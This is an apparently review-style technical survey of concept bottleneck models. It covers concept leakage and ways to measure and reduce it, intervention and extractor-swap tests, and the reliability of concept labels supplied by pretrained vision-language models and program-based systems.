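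All these measures require concept labels, which developers often lack. Developers without them can train several models to high accuracy on the task labels and compare the models' predicted concepts on the same images. If one model predicts a red light where another predicts a pedestrian, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

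## Can a concept carry information its name does not mention?

A reasoning shortcut gives a concept the wrong meaning, but leakage can occur even when the meaning is right. For example, a concept bottleneck model might have to distinguish two bird species using only the concepts "black wings" and "yellow belly". Both species have black wings and no yellow belly, so the true concept values are (1, 0) for every bird.

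| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Extractor's output | (0.95, 0) | (0.65, 0) |
| Printed explanation | black wings, no yellow belly | black wings, no yellow belly |
| Prediction | A | B |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, both 0.95 and 0.65 count as "true", so the concepts are 100% accurate. The inference layer applies a threshold of 0.8 to the same number and gets every species right. The two printed explanations are identical, so they cannot explain why the model chose one species over the other. The model distinguishes the species by the difference between 0.95 and 0.65, which reflects another feature of the picture, such as the shape of the tail, that the model has no concept for.

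### Why training produces the gap

Developers often train both parts of a concept bottleneck model at once, by minimising a joint loss:

loss = label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. To see what this loss rewards, suppose the inference layer computes the probability of species A as σ(10 × (c − 0.8)), where c is the value of "black wings" and σ is the sigmoid function. It then gives the correct species a probability of 0.82. If the extractor had output 0.95 for both species, the layer could only have guessed. The table gives the average log loss for each case, with both species equally common.

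| Output for species A and B | Label loss | Concept loss | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

At λ = 1, the leaky model in the second row has a lower loss than the clean model in the first. At λ = 5, the clean model has a lower loss than that leaky model, but the model in the last row has a lower loss than both. Its gap is much narrower, and its inference layer compensates with a multiplier of 150 instead of 10. A larger λ therefore shrinks the gap but doesn't remove the incentive to have one, although noise in the extractor's outputs will make very narrow gaps hard to use.

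Experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) show a similar pattern. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the model often learned the labels poorly or leaked more again.

They also found more leakage when the inference layer receives log-odds instead of probabilities. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 both have a concept loss of 0.001 or less, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5. The model can therefore vary the log-odds widely with almost no increase in concept loss.

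### Separate training and rounded values

Developers can remove the incentive by training the two parts separately. In *independent* training, the extractor learns from the concept labels and the inference layer learns from the true concept values, so neither adapts to the other. In *sequential* training, the extractor learns the same way, but the layer learns from the extractor's outputs. The species labels don't affect the extractor in this case, but the layer can still use any difference between species in the probabilities the extractor gives for the same concept. If species B usually sits in the shade, for example, the extractor may well give its black wings a lower probability. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

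Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that graded concept values let the inference layer use information about the label or about other concepts. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that an extractor can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. They recommended training the extractor and the inference layer independently, with rounded, or *hard*, concept values. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that this makes predictions less accurate because the two parts cannot adapt to each other. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding unnamed binary values for information the concepts omit, and by predicting the concepts one after another so that the model could learn how they are related.

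Parisini and colleagues write that a hard model has no leakage by definition, while Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's finding that hard concepts leak too, though less. They may disagree because they assume different training. Rounding removes the gap between 0.95 and 0.65, but an extractor can still encode the species in its mistakes, for instance by reporting a yellow belly for every bird of species B. In a model with 112 concepts, one such mistake lowers the concept accuracy for those birds by less than a percentage point. Parisini and colleagues call a model hard only if it was also trained independently, which keeps the inference layer from learning what the mistakes encode.

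The loss of accuracy can be large. On a task with 15 bird species, Moreau and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.2% for an independently trained model and 91.3% for a network without concepts.

### Missing concepts and simple layers

In the bird example, the model leaks because it lacks a concept it needs. Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatments from a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that hidden information.

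To test the effect of missing concepts, researchers removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets. The best accuracy a layer could reach from the true concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. In 14 of the 15 settings they compared, the models with missing concepts leaked more information.

Leakage can also occur when the concepts are complete but the inference layer is too simple. Suppose the label is the exclusive or of two concepts. A linear layer, which can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, cannot compute this from the true values. It can do so if the extractor distorts them:

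| True concepts | Extractor's output | Sum | Prediction (1 if the sum exceeds 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

Every concept is still correct at a threshold of 0.5, and every label is right. But the extractor has done the reasoning the inference layer was supposed to do. A user who reads the layer's weights will conclude that each concept makes the label more likely, which is false whenever the other concept is true. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine settings when they gave a linear layer a task it could not represent, and strong concept supervision generally did not compensate for this.

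### Measuring the leak

The measures proposed in 2025 use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. Parisini and colleagues define the *concepts-task leakage* of concept i as

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the predicted value and c_i the true one. A score of 0 means that the predicted concept reveals no more about the label than the true concept does. For the birds, the true value of "black wings" reveals nothing about the species and the predicted value reveals it completely, so the CTL is 1.

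Their second score, *interconcept leakage* (ICL), is measured in the same way and shows how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true ones do. In the task with the linear layer, the true concepts are independent if all four combinations are equally common. But each predicted value determines the other (0.4 always occurs with 1, for example), so the ICL is also 1.

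Makonnen and colleagues instead measure what all the predicted concepts together reveal about the label once the true concepts are known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This measure gives the maximum of 1 bit for the birds but 0 for the task with the linear layer, where the true concepts already determine the label. It therefore detects information that the concept list lacks, but not a layer's use of distorted values where clean ones would have been enough. CTL gives the distorted concepts in that task the maximum score of 1, but it scores one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of concept values reveals.

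Parisini and colleagues tested their scores, CTL and ICL, on pairs of models with nearly identical results on ordinary metrics. In one pair, trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, both models had 100% accuracy on concepts and labels. When the inference layers received the true concepts, one lost no accuracy, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a layer trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs they report, and both scores stayed close to zero for hard models.

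Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the value of another, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL had a higher correlation than the older score on all eight datasets, but ICL did on only five, although Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores are better throughout.

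Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much information leaked. They estimated the leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their log losses. The estimates mostly fell when the real leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information. In a preliminary test with trained bottleneck models, also on synthetic data, leakage fell as λ rose.

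### Interventions as a test

An older test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones and recomputes the label. If the inference layer uses each concept as its name describes, correct values should help it. In the bird example, every 0.65 becomes a 1, the layer predicts species A for all birds, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. In the task with the linear layer, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and accuracy falls to 25% because only the first of the four predictions is still right.

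Part of such a drop may be unavoidable, so Parisini and colleagues train a separate layer on the true concepts and measure how much more accurate it is on them than the model's own layer. For the linear layer, this gives a shortfall of up to 50 percentage points, since the best linear rule gets three of the four cases right. For the birds, it gives zero, because no layer can exceed 50% accuracy on concepts that are identical for both species. The corrected score therefore does not detect the leak in the bird example, although the uncorrected drop does.

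Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance after interventions as certain evidence of leakage, and good performance as only weak evidence against it. Certainty may be too strong a claim when a person corrects only some of the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting one concept but not a related one can give the layer a combination it never received in training. For example, if someone corrects "black wings" to true while "white wings" remains true, the prediction may get worse even without leakage.

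The test can also mislead in the opposite direction, as it does for *concept embedding models*. These represent each concept by two vectors, one for "true" and one for "false", which the network computes for each image. An intervention selects one of the vectors without changing it, so any leaked information in it remains. On the CUB bird dataset, such models kept essentially the same accuracy when up to 90% of their concepts were removed. This is hard to explain unless the remaining vectors carried much more information than their names suggest.

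Developers often expose concept embedding models to random interventions during training, which makes them respond better to corrections later. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including CUB, this training also made the vector for a concept's correct value contain more information about the label than the vector for its incorrect value. A correction can then improve the prediction because it selects a vector with more leaked information, not because the layer uses the concept properly. Stronger concept supervision also increased the information these vectors held about other concepts, whereas it reduces leakage in ordinary bottleneck models.

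### Swapping extractors and inference layers

An extractor and a layer that have learned a private code together should fail when someone separates them. Suppose a second model, trained on the same two species, leaks with the opposite gap and outputs 0.65 for species A and 0.95 for species B. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the second extractor combined with the first layer gets every bird wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a test. They train several models independently on the same concepts, combine the extractor of one with the inference layer of another, and measure the loss of accuracy:

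swap drop = accuracy of the original model − accuracy with another model's extractor.

The first test used CUB with 112 concepts, full concept labels and λ = 1. Five jointly trained models classified 70.7% of the birds correctly on average. When each model's extractor was paired with the other four models' layers, the average over the 20 combinations was 70.2%, a drop of 0.49 percentage points. One of the five extractors was weaker than the rest and lowered accuracy with every layer, including its own. The predicted concepts matched the concept labels in 95.7% of cases, and the layers scored 99.5% when given the true concepts.

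They also ruled out the possibility that the layers respond only to the number of concepts present. When they shuffled the true concept values between concepts, accuracy fell to 0.5%, the same as guessing at random among 200 species.

The CUB result is good evidence against a private code but weaker evidence against leakage in general. If species B sits in the shade in most photographs, every extractor may give its black wings a lower value, and the layers would still be interchangeable even though they use information about the shade. Leakage is also less necessary on CUB than on most tasks because, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, the usual version of the dataset gives each species its own fixed profile of concepts, so the concepts completely determine the label.

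A second experiment used weaker concept supervision. Each image showed a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and one of two sizes, on the left or right. The models had ten concepts for these properties and had to sort the images into five classes.

| λ | Original accuracy | Swapped accuracy | Agreement with concept labels | Layer's accuracy on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
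| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

Guessing among five classes gives 20% accuracy, so at λ = 0.01 the swapped models were at chance level, although the original ones were nearly perfect. The swapped models' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points because some pairs of models happened to use similar codes.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe this as leakage that task accuracy hides. But the concepts have also lost their meaning, since they agree with their labels only 52% of the time, and checking concept accuracy would have revealed the problem. The swap test would be most useful for a model whose concepts are accurate but leaky, like the one in the bird example. The experiment includes no such model, so it is unclear how well the test works in that case. The test does have the practical advantage that its images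 need task labels but not concept labels.

#### Training with several layers

As a remedy, they train one extractor with five inference layers and average the label losses, so a code that helps only one layer has little influence on the extractor. But linear layers that receive the same inputs would eventually converge on the same solution, so during training they set a different random 20% of the concept values to zero for each layer. This also prevents a layer from depending on a single concept or on the number of concepts present.

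A further stage penalises reliance on poorly detected concepts. Each concept k gets a reliability score r_k, which is its accuracy on validation images, averaged over images with and without the concept. Its weight in the penalty for image i is

ω_ik = (1 − r_k) + β × U_ik,

where U_ik measures how much several separately trained extractors disagree about the concept in that image. The training loss then increases by ω_ik times the sensitivity of the label loss to the concept's value. With β = 1, a concept with a reliability of 0.60 and a disagreement of 0.10 has a weight of 0.50, ten times that of a concept with a reliability of 0.95 and no disagreement.

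For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five extractors put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. All 112 concepts had passed the check for average reliability, so only the disagreement term indicated a problem with this image.

At λ = 0.1, training with five layers raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 50.5%, nearly double the starting figure but only half the accuracy of the original models. At λ = 0.01, the two methods reached 27.1% and 29.5%, a small gain given how much the results varied. Raising λ to 1 solved the problem completely without additional concept labels. On CUB, the penalty lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%.

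### Penalising leakage directly

Moreau and colleagues add a leakage term to the training loss of their f-CBM, a bottleneck model for images and text:

leakage loss = [(I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)]².

This is the CTL formula with a square in place of the cut-off at zero, so it also penalises concepts that reveal less about the label than they should. Gradient descent requires a smooth estimate of mutual information, which is obtained by drawing a small bell curve around each observed concept value and adding up the curves, once for all examples and once for each class. The term's weight rises gradually during training so that it doesn't disturb the concepts while they are first being learned.

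In their news classifier, the concept "athletic performance" carried information its name does not mention. Early in training, its values were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also distinguished articles about food, music and technology from one another. After the leakage loss took effect and the concept became more accurate, its values for these three categories were almost the same.

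Adding the leakage loss reduced average CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. ICL also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear inference layer with one that learns a separate curve for each concept's contribution to each class. This halved the concept error and reduced CTL by 30%, which fits the finding that overly simple layers cause leakage. In an intervention test, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

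These results are less conclusive than they look. The training minimises almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures, so a low CTL partly shows that the optimisation worked. Most of the reference values for the concepts also come from pretrained networks, so the loss treats any unrelated class information in them as part of the concept.

Moreau and colleagues also report that f-CBM has far less leakage than its competitors on all datasets. But on the bird task, with the larger of their two networks, f-CBM leaked more than the independently trained model, with a CTL of 0.045 compared with 0.025. The stronger finding is that f-CBM offers a better compromise between leakage and accuracy there, since its accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 72.3% for the independent model.

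### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on the grounds that concept lists are normally incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will require. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed values classified 73.3% correctly.

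He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the additional information to cover whatever the concepts omit about the label. *Localisation* requires a concept's contribution to the prediction to be in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds an extra term to the training loss, which is the label loss after all the concepts are replaced by their true values. He proves that minimising this term maximises sufficiency under certain assumptions. For localisation, he offers only the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution and that a localised solution is simpler.

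With this term, the hybrid model responded well to interventions, and its concepts were about as accurate as those of the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two inference layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two independent models that differed only in their random starting values (4.5). Without the term, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable than the clean one by the usual metrics.

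The overlap shows that the hybrid model uses its named concepts much as a clean model does, but not that these concepts account for the prediction, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed values can together outweigh five large ones. The clean model was less accurate than the hybrid model even when given all the true concepts, so the unnamed values must determine some of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, and he considers it a legitimate concern that leakage can make interventions unreliable when new data differ from the training data. He therefore defends leaky models as accurate and correctable, but gives up the claim that the printed concepts fully explain a prediction.

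Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found that the two conditions don't guarantee that such a model is correctable either. They prove that correcting the concepts can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit. Correcting the concepts could also lower a classifier's accuracy, though not without limit.

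Suppose an extractor misses black wings in backlit photographs, and one of the unnamed values records the backlighting. The inference layer learns that "no black wings" together with backlighting indicates a crow. If a user corrects "black wings" to true, the unnamed value stays the same, and the layer receives a combination that did not occur in training. Its prediction may then get worse even though the correction was right.

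In practice, users will correct only a few concepts, so Verghese and colleagues tested what happens when only some have been corrected. They trained hybrid models on 80 selections of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had before any correction. The increases in label loss were small, with an average maximum of 0.0054. Corrections tended to do more harm in models whose concepts left more of the task unexplained.

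Their solution is another loss term, which penalises every correction that makes the prediction worse:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, label loss after one more correction − label loss before it).

These corrections are sampled at random during training, since 50 concepts allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations of corrected and uncorrected values. The new term reduced the average maximum harm to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The term leaves the leakage in place and trains the model to handle corrections. Because the model was optimised to pass an intervention test, good results on that test are weak evidence that the named concepts determine the decision.

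## Are concepts named by pretrained models reliable?

Concept supervision requires a lot of labeling. The bird dataset CUB has about 4,800 training images and 112 concepts, or more than half a million yes-or-no labels, and most tasks have no concept labels. Many developers therefore use a pretrained model to identify the concepts in each image. This makes it easier to build a concept bottleneck model for a new task, but the meaning of the concepts depends on how well the pretrained model handles images of that kind.

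### Three sources of concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues study *post-hoc* concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to an already trained image network. The network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of numbers called activations. A *projection* converts these into one score per concept, usually by a weighted sum, and a classifier predicts the label from the scores. The methods differ mainly in how they train the projection to recognize concepts.

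Some developers use an auxiliary dataset with concept annotations for its images, such as Broden. To obtain the concept "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of other images, and use its weights as part of the projection.

*Label-free* models learn from the task's own images using CLIP, a vision-language model that maps pictures and phrases into the same space. The target score for "striped" is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase. A third method, VLG-CBM, uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase and gives each box a confidence score. An image counts as striped if at least one box for "striped" scores above a chosen threshold. In both methods, a language model can write the list of phrases.

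### Random concepts can be just as accurate

Most researchers have judged these models by label accuracy. To find out what this measure reveals about the concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the projection with random weights, which made its "concepts" meaningless.

A small example shows how a model built on random concepts can still classify accurately. Suppose a network has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its original classifier uses their sum. Two random concepts might have the scores s₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and s₂ = a₁ − a₂. Since (2s₁ − s₂) / 3 = a₁ + a₂, a linear classifier can compute the original sum from the random scores. If a developer named the scores "yellow belly" and "black crown", those names would appear in the model's explanations without any loss of accuracy.

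Real networks have many more activations, but these tend to vary along relatively few directions. If they lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly:

a = U(PU)⁺s,

where s is the list of scores, P contains the random weights, U is a basis of the subspace, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here reverses the multiplication by PU. For activations on a curved surface, the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations.

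On CIFAR-100, the random model's accuracy approached the unrestricted network's as the researchers added concepts. Models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random ones. The pattern was similar on CUB and two other datasets. The named concepts may still be meaningful, but the models' accuracy isn't evidence that they are, because meaningless concepts would do about as well.

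### The oracle-head test

The next test replaces the trained classifier, or head, with an *oracle head*, which applies the true rule connecting concepts to classes. The oracle head receives the model's predicted concepts, whereas an intervention gives true concepts to the trained head. Any information encoded in the predicted concepts that only the trained head can decode therefore no longer helps classification.

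Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the test on Elements, a synthetic dataset with known concepts. Each task image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. There are 36 classes, so guessing gives about 3% accuracy.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
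| several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| out-of-domain images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| task images, CLIP similarities | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| task images, DINOv3 similarities | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head scores at least 99% in every row, even where the concepts are badly wrong. The out-of-domain images have the same concept labels as the task images but look like abstract patterns. The projection was 98% accurate on these images, so a developer who tested it only on them would have found nothing wrong.

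Average concept accuracy can mislead too. Grounding DINO's labels lead to an average concept accuracy of 85%, compared with 56% for CLIP's, but the oracle head then gets almost every class wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector had trouble recognising when a concept was present. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a model that predicts "absent" too often is still right about most concepts, but the true rule needs all three properties to identify the class.

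The second row has the opposite pattern, with a concept accuracy of 70% and an oracle-head score of 99%. Its projection weights had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with those learned from the true labels, so the concept scores were probably in the right order and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong. This similarity is not dependable for every method, though. The model with 25% random label errors had a similarity of only 0.02 but got 98% of the concepts right.

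### Random and systematic errors

Even though a quarter of its labels were wrong, the model with random errors did so well because 75% of the striped objects still had the label "striped", compared with 25% of the others. A projection trained on these labels learns to output about 0.75 for striped objects and 0.25 for the rest, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly.

Systematic errors do not average out like this. If a vision-language model reports a boat in every picture that contains water, the projection learns to detect water, and more pictures of the same kind only reinforce the mistake. Schmalwasser and colleagues express the difference as a condition for linear projections:

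E[(c̃ − c) × a] = 0 for every activation a,

where c̃ is the supplied label and c the true one. If the condition holds, training on the supplied labels gives a projection that is also optimal for the true labels. It holds when the labels are correct, and also when their errors cancel out across the activations. Strictly speaking, random flips violate it, because a flip always lowers the label of a striped object and raises that of a plain one. They pull the outputs towards 0.5 but do not push them across it.

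Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. On Elements, Grounding DINO has the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so they conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. But the ranking by oracle-head score is the reverse, with Grounding DINO at 4%, CLIP at 54% and DINOv3 at 78%. The correlations differ very little and don't account for the size of the errors, which also matters under the researchers' theory. Computing them also requires true concept labels, which developers who use these methods usually lack.

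Their check for auxiliary datasets is more practical because it needs no concept labels for the task. Developers train a second classifier to tell auxiliary images from task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence between the datasets is

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 50%, which gives a divergence of 0, while an error rate of 5% gives 1.8. An upper bound on the concept error for the task includes half the divergence, provided the concept means the same thing in both datasets. On Elements, the divergence correlated above 0.9 with the change in concept error between datasets. For CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85, but this is weaker evidence because two datasets can be paired as source and target in only four ways.

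### From synthetic shapes to photographs

Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the difference between the natural images it learned from and those in Elements, which show geometric shapes on a white background. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked labels from pretrained models against expert annotations on both synthetic scenes and photographs, so the two can be compared. The table gives precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the model finds), averaged over concepts.

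| Labelling model | Synthetic scenes (Shapes3d) | Faces (CelebA) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Grounding DINO's labels are close to the experts' on birds but very poor on synthetic scenes, so its 4% on Elements may not carry over to other tasks. Faces are also natural photographs, but it finds only about half of their true labels. Debole and colleagues suggest that label quality depends on whether the model's training data included both similar images and similar descriptions. Even accurate labels can contain systematic errors. On the 50 CUB concepts that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined, the errors of Grounding DINO, CLIP and DINOv3 all correlated with the activations.

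Debole and colleagues also trained bottleneck models on such labels, using the same list of concepts for every model. They scored the concepts by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of images and 0.5 for a random one. On CUB, the model trained on expert labels reached 0.91 and VLG-CBM reached 0.79. The label-free model reached only 0.25, but its F1 score for predicting species was 0.68, close to the expert-trained model's 0.69. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than random and hard to interpret, so the comparison between models is more informative than the exact value.

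In their original evaluations, VLG-CBM and label-free models achieved higher accuracy with much longer lists of concepts written by language models, sometimes up to ten thousand. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list carries more information about the label even when the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful. The experiments with random projections support this explanation.

A compromise is to collect a few expert labels and use the pretrained model to help extend them to other images. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that transfers the experts' judgements to images that the vision-language model represents similarly to the labelled ones. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each predicted concept. Concept accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added expert labels, particularly when the method chose which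 labels to request.

### Programs and symbols from pretrained models

NS-CL learned its concepts and parser from questions about the task. Newer systems take such parts from pretrained models without further training, and they divide the work in different ways.

| Approach | Pretrained models supply | The computer executes |
|---|---|---|
| visual programming | the program and the results of many of its steps | the steps in the printed order |
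| neuro-symbolic prompting | the symbols for each input | a program that people wrote |
| Vision-Language Programs | a vocabulary and a description of each image | a program found by automatic search |

The trace is a reliable record of the operations in the last column. Readers have to take the rest on trust.

In visual programming, a language model writes a program that calls other pretrained models, for example to locate an object or answer a question about the image. *Visual Programming* (2022) describes an early system, VisProg, and includes a manual check of about 100 traces per task. On GQA, a dataset of questions about images, incorrect programs were the most common source of error, affecting 16% of the samples. On a task with pairs of photographs, the weak point was the question-answering model that the program called, and the researchers estimated that a better one could raise performance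 by up to 24%.

*PropTest* (2024) points out that generated code can run without errors and still contain the wrong logic. It automatically generates tests that check, for example, whether the answer has the right data type. A data-type test will catch a program that returns a word instead of a number, but not one that counts cats when the question is about dogs. *PropTest* also notes that many systems fall back on an ordinary vision-language model when the code fails. The answer then comes from that model, so the failed program cannot explain it.

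#### Prompting for the symbols

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) keep a human-written program and prompt a pretrained model for the symbols. They argue that this avoids the reasoning shortcuts that training on final answers can cause.

One task is to identify plants from photographs of leaves, using a decision tree based on margin, shape and texture. In one photograph, the leaf was folded and looked oblong. Gemini, the prompted model, described it as oblong, and the tree gave the wrong species. Scallop, which was trained on the task, output "elliptical" and got the species right. Elliptical is the correct shape for that species, but nobody could confirm it from the photograph.

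To see how common this was, Stein and colleagues examined the cases that the trained system got right and the prompted one got wrong. The trained system had used the correct symbols in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on the leaves and none on CLUTRR, a set of texts about family relationships. People asked to judge the leaf symbols considered 58.8% of the trained system's margins and 60.0% of its shapes wrong, but they often disagreed, and their agreement on texture was barely better than chance.

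These figures are good evidence that much of the trained system's advantage came from wrong symbols. They are much weaker evidence that prompted symbols are reliable, because the sample excludes every case the prompted system answered correctly. The program also caused some of the prompted system's wrong answers. In one CLUTRR example, the prompted model extracted the correct relationships, but the program could not derive the answer from them.

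#### Searching for the program

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, address tasks in which the system must find the rule itself from a few images that satisfy it and a few that don't. A vision-language model first proposes words for relevant objects, properties and actions. It then describes each image in these words, for example as "birthday cake" and "candles, colorful". A search procedure tries programs on the descriptions and keeps the one that classifies the most example images correctly. If several do equally well, it picks the most probable one under a grammar that gives more weight to words common in the images that satisfy the rule.

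When a vision-language model states a rule directly, the rule can contradict the examples the model was given. In one task, a model proposed "contains candle or candles" although one of the negative images also contained candles. In a Vision-Language Program, the printed rule is the one that classifies the image, so such a contradiction shows up as an error during the search. On CLEVR-Hans3, which has synthetic scenes with complex rules, Vision-Language Programs raised the accuracy of five open models from 46–50% to 66–86%. On COCOLogic, which has photographs with logical rules, accuracy fell for two of the five.

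These scores measure the accuracy of the classifications, not of the descriptions, which contained errors. Kimi-VL produced malformed descriptions in about 13% of COCOLogic cases, and several models left out the size of objects even though they could perceive it. If a description omits size, no program can use it, so the search can only return a rule that fits the examples without referring to size.

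Reading the programs also revealed a confounder. Some programs based on Qwen3-VL used the colours red and gold, which accompanied the correct class in the example images but were not part of the true rule. Users can find this kind of error because the colours appear in the program. If the model instead labelled anything with candles as a cake, the program would contain only the word "cake", and users would have to compare the model's descriptions with the images to find the error.

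GPT-5 was the most capable model in these tests, and newer models may well describe images more accurately.

### Auditing one concept at a time

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested concepts supplied by pretrained models by covering parts of the image. If a model reports blood vessels in a photograph of the retina, its confidence should fall when the vessels are hidden and stay about the same when something irrelevant is hidden. The researchers compared MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on 40 retinal photographs from four datasets. They divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them.

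The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence a mask removes and how much the concept's value changes. A separate stability test adds a date to the image and measures how much the explanation still relies on the same evidence, with 1 meaning complete overlap. The ranges below cover the four datasets.

| Concept | Faithfulness, MedSAM | Faithfulness, Qwen2.5-VL | Stability, MedSAM | Stability, Qwen2.5-VL |
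|---|---|---|---|---|
| lesion | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 |
| blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.60–1.00 |
| optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.17–0.38 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither model is consistently better, and a single score for a whole model would hide large differences between its concepts. Qwen2.5-VL's vessel concept responded to the removal of vessels in all four datasets, with a statistically significant correlation in each. Its lesion concept was almost perfectly stable but responded only weakly when the masks hid lesions. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence that a concept is reliable, since a concept that did not depend on the image at all would be perfectly stable.

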